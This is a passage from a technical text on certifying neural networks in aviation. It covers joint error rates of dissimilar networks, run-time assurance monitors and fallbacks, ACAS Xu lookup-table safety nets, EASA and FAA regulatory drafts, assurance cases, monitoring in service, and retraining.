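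Networks can have common-cause failures without sharing any code or data, because some images are hard for both. In the earlier example, a network missed 10 per cent of signs in fog and 0.5 per cent otherwise, and fog made up 2 per cent of operations. Its average miss rate was 0.69 per cent. Suppose a second network has the same rates, and the two err independently within each kind of weather. Both then miss

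0.02 × (10%)² + 0.98 × (0.5%)² ≈ 0.022%

of all signs. Squaring the average gives 0.0048 per cent, which is nearly five times too low. Fog alone causes that difference, and low sun, dirt on the camera and worn paint would add to it.

A team has to measure how often the second network is wrong when the first one is. Dmitriev and colleagues describe the spread of the overlaps as consistent with their efforts to make the networks dissimilar. But the overlaps only show how two boxes around a detected sign differ. A sign that both networks missed produces no boxes, so it does not appear in the distribution.

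Measuring joint errors requires running both networks on the same labelled images. This sits awkwardly with the project's requirement to train and test them on independent datasets, so the team would need an additional test set for both. It could then calculate the correlation between the errors,

φ = (P(both wrong) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the networks always fail together. With a tenth of errors shared, φ is only about 0.1. Such a correlation looks negligible, yet it is enough to make joint errors 100 times as frequent.

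By the 3/m rule, the team needs about 300 independent errors by the first network, none of them repeated by the second, to claim with 95 per cent confidence that the second network repeats fewer than 1 per cent of the first one's errors. If the first network makes one error in 1,000 images, collecting 300 errors takes about 300,000 independent test images. Combining the 1 per cent limit with the first network's error rate would support a joint error rate of about one in 100,000. Directly confirming a joint rate of one in a million would take ten times as many images, or three million.

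### Run-time assurance

The safety monitor in the sign classifier can compare two networks, but it has no better source of information than the networks themselves. Run-time assurance adds a trusted monitor that watches an untrusted function and switches to a trusted fallback before the aircraft gets into danger. The standards body ASTM International has published F3269, a standard practice for such designs in aircraft, and Dmitriev and colleagues plan to study how their dissimilar networks would fit into it.

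This architecture is attractive for certification because engineers can write the monitor, the switch and the fallback as ordinary programs and develop them as rigorously as the hazard requires. An applicant can then argue that the untrusted function needs less rigorous development, because the fallback can recover the aircraft even after that function's worst output.

For example, a pilotless aircraft that a neural network steers along the taxiways must not cross a holding line without the controller's permission. The monitor's inputs are the aircraft's position from satellite navigation, the line's position from a map, and whether the controller has given permission. The fallback applies the brakes.

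If the monitor waits until the aircraft crosses the line, the brakes come on too late. It has to switch while there is still room to stop, which means as soon as the distance to the line falls to

d = v·t + v²/(2a) + u

Here v is the aircraft's speed, t is the time the system takes to notice the problem, switch over and build up brake pressure, a is the deceleration, and u is the possible error in the measured position. With a deceleration of 6 m/s² and a position error of up to 3 m, the distances are:

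| Taxiing speed | Switching distance if t = 0.5 s | Switching distance if t = 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 knots | 8 m | 13 m |
| 30 knots | 31 m | 46 m |

This monitor tests only whether the aircraft can still stop before the line, without analysing the image or checking whether the network has detected the sign. It allows any network output while the aircraft can still stop, so the network's generalisation error affects how often the brakes come on but does not let the aircraft cross the line.

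A larger margin makes the system safer but triggers the fallback more often when it isn't needed. If t is 0.5 seconds, a network that brakes gently, at 2 m/s², and stops about four metres short of the line will never trigger the fallback. If it stops two metres short, it will trigger the fallback every time, because the monitor has to allow for the position error. The design also needs a rule for returning control to the network, or the system may switch back and forth near the limit.

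The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the monitor's inputs. An outdated map can put the line in the wrong place, and ice can make a deceleration of 6 m/s² impossible. The engineers must choose t, a and u for the worst conditions in the operational design domain. The monitor should not depend on the camera that the network uses.

A safety cage, as the European space handbook calls it, follows the same principle. A simple cage might limit a command instead of replacing it, for example by reducing any steering angle above five degrees to five. This prevents a sudden swerve, but the aircraft can still drift steadily in the wrong direction.

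Many functions have no simple boundary like a holding line, and the monitor then has to judge the network's outputs. In that case the fallback cannot help with errors that the monitor misses. Let e be the network's error rate, d the share of errors that the monitor catches, s the share of outputs that it rejects and g the chance that the fallback fails when the system needs it. The system fails with a probability of about

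e · (1 − d) + s · g

With the monitor from the earlier example, e is 1 per cent, d is 95 per cent and s is 2.9 per cent. If the fallback fails once in 1,000 uses, the two terms are 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. A perfect fallback would reduce the total by only about 5 per cent, so the engineers should improve the monitor first. The American report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* covers both run-time assurance and contingency management, which is how an aircraft responds after something goes wrong.

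### Networks with a table behind them

Engineers already have a trusted fallback for the collision avoidance system ACAS Xu, because its tables list the correct output for every situation. The system takes the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, both speeds and the time until the two aircraft lose safe vertical separation. It looks up one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The tables need about 4 GB, more than most avionics computers can hold, so researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce them in much less space.

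The networks make mistakes, and their average accuracy does not show in which states. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five widely used networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of states where the correct advisory was "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 per cent of states where the aircraft had to turn. If 95 per cent of states needed no turn, the first of these networks would still agree with the tables in about 96 per cent of all states.

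*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021) proposes a hybrid that uses the networks only where somebody has verified them against the tables:

1. Engineers divide the space of possible encounters into boxes whose corners are neighbouring entries in the table.
2. For each box, a verifier calculates every advisory that the network could give anywhere inside.
3. If each of these is also the table's advisory at one of the corners, the network may handle the box.
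4. If not, or if the verifier cannot decide, the box and its table entries go into a store called the safety net.
5. In flight, a small checking program looks for the current state in the safety net. If it finds the state there, it uses the table entry, and otherwise it asks the network.

Unlike in run-time assurance, the engineers have found all the errors before the flight, so the checking program only has to look them up in a list and doesn't have to detect them as they happen.

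The team first ran a fast but cautious tool, which took about 15 minutes. They then ran slower, more exact tools on the boxes it left undecided, which took between 48 and 63 hours. There were only 304,000 boxes because the team had fixed the speeds of both aircraft and considered only encounters at the same height. Including all the speeds in the table would give about 37 million boxes, 121 times as many, and the slower tools would need eight to ten months at the same pace. The paper argues that the chosen speeds usually represent the worst case, but some speed combinations remain without a proof because this is not always true.

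In 87 per cent of the boxes, all the corners have the same advisory, so the network has to give that advisory. The rule is weaker in the other boxes. If the table gives "strong left" at one corner and "strong right" at another, the network may give either one anywhere in the box, and could alternate between them as the aircraft moves.

In the certification argument, the tables are the specification. A network that matches them everywhere, with the safety net's help, meets its requirements on every input, so no unseen inputs remain and nobody has to estimate a generalisation error. The paper presents this as an assurance case of 120 elements, a structured argument that links each claim to its evidence. It also includes simulated encounters that compare the hybrid with the original tables, in case matching a standardised table is not enough to convince an authority. A later paper, *Toward the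 certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, turns the argument into patterns based on the aviation committee's unfinished standard.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, apply the idea to two simplified open-source systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They run each network on every entry in its table and store the entries it gets wrong. The networks reproduce at least 97 per cent of the data. Together, the networks and stored exceptions take up just over a thousandth of the space of the original table for the turning system, and less than a tenth for the climb and descent system. The team trained and tested on the same data, which would normally be a serious mistake but is appropriate here because the table covers the whole task and the networks are meant to memorise it.

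Even a poor network is safe under this method, but it needs a longer list of exceptions. Engineers can therefore trade network size against list size without affecting the guarantee. The best compromise was a network with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 nodes each.

Christensen and colleagues, however, check the network only at the table entries, not in the boxes between them, where real encounters almost always fall. If the system rounds the state to the nearest entry before querying the network, as the original tables require, the guarantee covers every input the network receives. If it passes on the exact state, the network's output is unverified. The full ACAS X tables are also up to 10,000 times larger than these test systems, so the list of exceptions might grow too long.

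Boniol and colleagues question whether the function needs a network. They store the table as a binary decision diagram, a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, with identical branches stored only once. One table with nearly 90 million states shrinks to 483,638 nodes and still gives the original advisory for every state. Like the networks of Christensen and colleagues, the diagram stores only the chosen advisory and not the scores of the others, which in itself saves space. For a function with a complete table, an exact diagram seems the better choice if it fits on the computer, because it needs neither a list of exceptions nor an argument about learning.

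Matching the table also does not prove that the aircraft will avoid each other, because avoidance depends on a whole sequence of advisories. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed complete encounters with the networks alone. They found the networks unsafe even when assuming perfect sensors, ideal manoeuvres, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight. A safety net would correct the networks wherever they depart from the table, but it would also preserve any flaw in the table itself.

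### When no safe fallback exists

The ACAS Xu hybrid works because engineers had a complete table of correct answers before anyone trained a network. No such table exists for photographs of runway signs. If a conventional program could read the signs as well as a network, the manufacturer would install that program instead. A fallback for a vision function therefore has to do something simpler than the function it replaces, such as stopping.

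Whether stopping is safe depends on where the aircraft is. Stopping on a quiet taxiway delays the aircraft, but stopping on an active runway can cause the collision that the system was meant to prevent. A monitor would have to keep the taxiing aircraft from entering the runway unless the aircraft could leave it without the network's help.

In the air there is no equivalent of stopping. During a landing, the usual fallback is a go-around, in which the aircraft climbs away and tries again. On a normal approach it descends at about 3.6 m/s. If the system takes two seconds to react and the aircraft then slows its descent at 1 m/s², it loses

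3.6 × 2 + 3.6² / (2 × 1) ≈ 14 m

before it starts to climb. Below that height, a go-around can no longer keep it off the ground. A network that has guided the aircraft to the wrong place by then has no fallback behind it, and an aircraft that is short of fuel may have none even earlier.

Many current proposals use a pilot as the fallback. In the simplest version of the sign reader, which reads signs aloud, the pilot can see the signs anyway, so a blocked output does little harm. The version that warns the crew relies on a pilot who is still paying attention and has time to act. At 30 knots the aircraft covers 46 m during the three-second reaction time that Pai assumes, so a warning that the output is invalid has to come well before the aircraft reaches the sign. The pilotless version has no crew to receive that warning.

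Without a fallback, the network's own error rate has to meet the system's safety target. For a hazardous failure, that target is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, far lower than tests of an image network can demonstrate. A second network helps only to the extent that the team can show the two rarely fail together. For the pilotless aircraft, adding information that does not come from a camera would probably be more useful. A surveyed map, a reliable position and a clearance sent as data establish where the aircraft may go, leaving the network to detect what the map does not contain, such as a vehicle on the taxiway.

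## Obtaining approval and keeping it valid in service

ML components have no finished standard comparable to DO-178C, so the applicant and the authority have to agree on the evidence project by project.

### Rules and drafts in autumn 2026

| Document | Status | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Existing airworthiness rules | In force | Binding on every aircraft system, with or without machine learning |
| EU AI Act | In force since 1 August 2024, with duties phased in | Binding, but reaches aircraft through aviation's own rules |
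| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposed on 10 November 2025 | None yet |
| EASA's domain-specific proposal | Still to come in September 2026 | None yet |
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 | Guidance |
| EASA's concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published on 3 June 2026, open for comment until 12 August | Draft guidance |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 | None yet, and it would still need recognition by the authorities |
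| FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance | Published in 2024 | Strategy without detailed rules |

NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, contains EASA's specifications on AI trustworthiness and covers systems that assist people or work with them. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will then fit the general specifications to individual areas of aviation. EASA also plans to write acceptable means of compliance, which are recognised ways of meeting a rule. Adopting the general text alone would therefore leave a manufacturer without much of the detail it needs.

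The proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, including operations with no person present. EASA describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap.

The industry standard, ED-324, is late. Its first ballot at SAE International produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025, SAE and EUROCAE were aiming to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's page for the responsible committee, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft and gives the end of the year as the target. The companion report on use cases has been delayed further, from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027, so the first applicants may have to work without its examples. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's main concern is that the standard will arrive too late to support the agency's rulemaking. Issue 1 of the standard also leaves out information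 security and human factors.

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. Its roadmap starts with low-criticality functions and with models that do not learn in service. The FAA's June 2026 research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, recommends new standards and certification processes for AI, but it does not change what applicants must do. A notice from Britain's military aviation regulator (MAA, 2025) similarly recommends fixed models, a defined operational design domain and system designs that make the AI less critical.

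### Agreeing on the evidence

EASA handles the gap with special conditions and certification review items. Special conditions are extra requirements for one product with a novel feature, and certification review items record how the applicant and EASA settled a question. Both draw on the objectives in the concept papers, so an objective that is otherwise only guidance can become binding for one project.

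The American counterpart is the issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how Collins Aerospace used one for a function that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Collins chose a DAL D function so that it and the FAA could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence. It sent the FAA a white paper on the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how such evidence can satisfy the regulations. The method applies to several FAA equipment standards.

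This is a precedent, but a limited one. An approved issue paper settles the method but does not by itself approve a product. The Collins network also imitates an existing algorithm, so engineers can presumably calculate the right answer for any number of test inputs. A team with a camera system has to collect and label its test data, and would have to argue from scratch that those data are good enough.

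That argument should happen before the team collects most of its images. If the authority rejects simulated fog after two years of work, the team may have to start again. EASA recommends early, non-binding technical exchanges for this reason. It suggests authorities first ask for the intended function, operating limits, human role, data sources, validation evidence and plan for monitoring in service.

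The applicant then draws up a compliance matrix, a table with one row for each requirement. The row for LM-06, which covers the step from training to inference, might name the comparison between the trained and converted models, the report that will contain the results, and the engineer responsible. It would also state whether the applicant relies on the converter without checking its output, because that decides whether the converter needs qualification. Rows that nobody can fill in the usual way, such as the one for tracing weights to requirements, are handled in a review item or an issue paper.

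### An assurance case for the sign alert

A full matrix shows that every requirement has some evidence, but not that this evidence is enough to conclude that the system is safe. An assurance case is the argument for that conclusion. It divides a safety claim into smaller claims until evidence supports each one.

For the version of the sign reader that alerts the crew to "No Entry" signs, Pai's limit is one missed sign in 5,000. If a conventional program also compares the network's detections with an airport map and warns the crew when the network misses a mapped sign, the main claim is that at most one sign in 5,000 triggers neither warning.

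The team tests the network on 3,000 independent approaches without a miss, which supports a miss rate below one in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. A perfect result leaves no real misses on which to test the map check, so the team switches off the network's detections on 14 more approaches, and the check warns every time. If it worked only 80 per cent of the time, the chance of 14 successes would be 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4 per cent. The team can therefore claim that it fails less than one time in five. Together the two results give

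1/1,000 × 1/5 = 1/5,000

with at least 90 per cent confidence that both limits hold. Without the map check, the team would need 15,000 approaches.

| Claim | Evidence | Where an assessor should press |
|---|---|---|
| The operational design domain matches the airline's real use | Airport and weather records | Conditions that no parameter describes, such as dirt on a sign |
| The network misses fewer than one sign in 1,000 | 3,000 approaches without a miss | Approaches that the team discarded, and earlier uses of the same test data |
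| The installed version behaves like the tested one | Comparison on the aircraft's computer | Whether the comparison included the camera and its image processing |
| The map check catches at least four misses in five | 14 approaches with detections switched off, and DO-178C evidence for the program | Age of the map and position errors |
| The crew reacts in time | Simulator trials with pilots | The false alarm rate, and whether the pilots expected a failure |
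| The other claims remain true in service | Monitoring plan | Who studies the recordings, and what would make them suspend the system |

The discarded approaches matter because they can change the failure rate that the evidence supports. Suppose the team removed one miss from the results because it blamed a camera fault. If the assessor puts the miss back, one miss in 3,000 supports a rate of only about one in 630, and the main claim weakens to one in 3,200.

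Another weak point is that the multiplication assumes the map check works as well on signs that the network misses as on other signs. A newly installed sign may be missing from the map and have a design that was not in the training data. If half of the network's misses were at such signs, the crew could get no warning at one sign in 2,000, and 14 tests at old signs would not have shown this.

For the first row, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's operation into evidence about the learned component. An assessor should pick a few conditions, such as dusk at a particular airport, and trace each one from the operating assumptions to the data requirements and the test results.

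### Process evidence or measured performance

The sign alert's case uses records of how the team worked as well as measurements of the result. Regulators disagree about which should carry more weight. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that ED-324 emphasises the development process over the evaluation of the model that will fly. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics and show that the deployed system meets them:

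- how closely the outputs agree with the expected ones
- how the model behaves inside and outside its operational design domain
- the expected error
- the statistical confidence in the output
- the sensitivity to changes in the input
- the completeness of the data

The argument for measurement is that a good process does not guarantee a good model. Two teams can follow the same procedures but train on different images and produce models with miss rates of 1 and 10 per cent, a difference that only a test will reveal. Process evidence is more informative for handwritten software, which reviewers can read at each stage, than for a file of weights.

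Supporters of process evidence can reply that a test score means little unless somebody knows where the test images came from. A record of how the team divided the images would reveal that near-identical frames were in both the training and the test set, but examining the deployed model would not. A disciplined process may also prevent errors too rare for any feasible test to find, although it is hard to say how many.

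The positions differ less than they seem to. EASA's objectives include measured performance and verified bounds, and the FAA's list includes data completeness, which cannot be measured on the finished model. Where a realistic test can be large enough to show whether the function meets the required rate, approval should depend on the measurement, and the most valuable process records are those that make it credible. Where no realistic test is large enough, process records do not replace the missing measurement, and the function needs an architecture that limits the damage from errors.

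Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the disagreement between the FAA and EASA may force companies to do the certification work twice. They want the two agencies to accept each other's findings under the existing US–EU safety agreement.

### The approval that has not come

The best-known candidate for a first approval is the traffic detection system from Daedalean, the Swiss company that worked with EASA on the W-shaped process. It uses cameras and a neural network to detect other aircraft and warn the pilot. The expected approval date has moved several times. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave early 2025. AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025) gave the end of that year for two versions, PilotEye for aeroplanes and Ailumina Vista for helicopters, both meant to reach DAL C. By then the authorities had completed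 two of their four audits, which normally cover planning, development, verification and the final results. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* later quoted Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, on a traffic detection system "potentially certified early in 2026", but did not name the applicant.

No public announcement of an approval has followed, so DAL C remains the applicant's target, and there is no published certification evidence. Daedalean points to a 140-page report that the FAA published in 2022 after joint flight tests, but that project concerned landing guidance. Bas Gouverneur of Daedalean told the journalist Alex Scerri in 2025 that the company had developed a certification method with both authorities, but as with the Collins issue paper, agreement on a method does not mean that a product has been approved. Destinus (2026), a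 company active in defence and civil aviation, announced in January that it had bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs and that the technology would continue to support civil aviation.

In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first application in another kind of system, which warns pilots that the aircraft may run off the end of the runway. Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026) reports that such a system received European certification in July. A program can predict stopping distance with ordinary physics, so this counts as a machine-learning approval only with evidence that Embraer's product contains a trained model.

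### Monitoring after approval

Under EASA's proposal, organisations would define performance indicators, detect deviations from them and keep traceable records, as EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. The records also help accident investigators.

An aircraft is unlikely to keep every image, but saving only the images that trigger an alarm would leave out the errors that the monitor missed. Suppose a fleet passes 100,000 "No Entry" signs in a year and the map check raises an alarm at 500 of them. Engineers examine all 500 and find 60 real misses by the network. They have not yet checked the other 99,500 signs, among which the limit of one in 5,000 allows about 20 misses without an alarm. They label a random sample of 3,000 of these signs and find no miss. That result is still consistent with up to about 100 misses without an alarm, five times the limit. To support the limit,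 they would have to label about 15,000 signs without finding a miss, as many as a direct test before approval would have needed.

People also have to find those signs by watching complete recordings, because in a silent miss, neither the network nor the map reported the sign.

Drift is a gradual change in the inputs or in the model's performance. Engineers can detect some of it from alarm counts, without labels. If the fleet passes 10,000 signs a month and 0.5 per cent normally raise an alarm, engineers expect 50 alarms a month, with a standard deviation of about seven. A common rule is to investigate any count more than three standard deviations above the average, which here means 72 or more. A doubling to 100 alarms would exceed that threshold in the first month. A rise to 60 would usually stay below it in any one month, but over six months it adds up to 360 alarms instead of 300, which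 is above the six-month threshold of 352.

A rise in the number of alarms does not identify the cause, since an outdated map, a scratched lens and an unfamiliar type of sign would all produce one. A fall can also indicate a problem, because a broken monitor raises no alarms. Engineers should also look at each airport separately, since the fleet's average can hide a problem with one repainted sign.

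Deciding what to report is harder for a machine-learning component than for conventional software. When a conventional program breaks a requirement, engineers record a problem and look for the bug. A sign reader that misses one sign in 10,000 is performing better than its requirement, so a single miss may not count as a defect. The monitoring plan should therefore define in advance what triggers a report. Possible triggers are a miss rate above the approved limit and repeated misses of the same sign, which suggest a cause that engineers can find and remove.

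The recordings also contain information about the pilots. The European Cockpit Association, quoted by Halldale, accepts use of the recordings only with the pilots' collective consent and opposes using them for punishment or commercial gain. If some airlines' pilots refuse, the sample may no longer represent the fleet.

### What service experience cannot prove

A large fleet accumulates flight hours quickly, but not quickly enough to demonstrate the strictest failure-rate targets. A fleet of 500 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, logs 1.5 million hours annually. One year without a failure supports a claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Supporting a claim of 10⁻⁷ would take 20 years without a failure, and 10⁻⁹ would take 2,000.

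Those figures hold only if somebody notices every failure. If crews notice only one in ten, a year without a report supports a claim no stronger than 2 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour. The count of service hours also restarts when a new model replaces the old one, unless the applicant can show that the experience carries over. A company that retrains every two years therefore collects at most three million hours on one version.

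A short calculation shows how little a clean record proves by itself. Suppose engineers begin with no idea of the failure rate and treat all rates as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the probability of a further s hours without one is

P = t / (t + s)

so 1.5 million clean hours give only an even chance of another 1.5 million. A system that really failed once in a billion hours would get through them with a probability of 99.85 per cent. The difference has to come from evidence that engineers had before the system entered service, such as a proof or a reliable fallback.

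Service data can disprove a claimed failure rate much more easily than they can confirm it. One confirmed failure within the first 1.5 million hours would be very unlikely if the true rate were 10⁻⁹ per hour. However, the authority would learn that the claim was wrong only after the failure had occurred on an aircraft with people on board.

### Retrained models and new tool versions

EASA does not intend to let approved systems learn in operation. Engineers retrain the model on the ground and introduce the new version as a controlled change. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that changing the aircraft's computer or the development environment calls for an analysis of which objectives to reassess, and that the earlier certification does not carry over automatically. The table applies this to the sign alert:

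| Change | What it reopens | What can usually stand |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with more images | Checks on the new data, the measured error, the comparison after conversion and the settings of any monitor derived from the old model | The requirements, the map check and the tool qualifications |
| New converter or compiler, same weights | The comparison with the trained model, tests and timing on the aircraft's computer, and any qualification of the old tool version | The training data and the trained model's test results |
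| New training framework, not yet used for a new model | Nothing in the installed product | All evidence for the installed model |
| New camera | Whether the old images still represent what the network receives, and therefore the measured error | The map check, if it does not use the camera |
| New airport | Coverage of the operational design domain and the miss rate there | The evidence for the other airports |

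When the converter changes, the team can resolve most questions about tool error by comparing outputs. Retraining changes the generalisation error, so the team has to measure it again even if the tools stay the same.

A retrained model can make fewer errors overall and still fail on inputs the old model handled correctly. Suppose the old model misses 100 of 10,000 test signs and the retrained one misses 80, with 50 signs missed by both. The update fixed 50 misses and introduced 30. If most of the 30 are at one airport, the update makes the product worse for the airline there. The net gain of 20 is also only modest evidence that the new model is better overall. The models differ on 80 signs, and if they were equally good, the numbers of fixed and new misses would typically differ by about √80, or nine.

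Recordings from service are the obvious source of images for retraining. The team should set some recorded approaches aside at random before anyone studies them, because it will need fresh ones to test the next model. Images chosen because they triggered an alarm are useful for training, but a test using only those images would measure performance on the hardest cases rather than in ordinary operation.

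A tool update can also cast doubt on finished work. If a team learns from the release notes for a new test harness that the old version skipped damaged images without a warning, it has to find out whether that happened in the approval test, even if it never installs the update.
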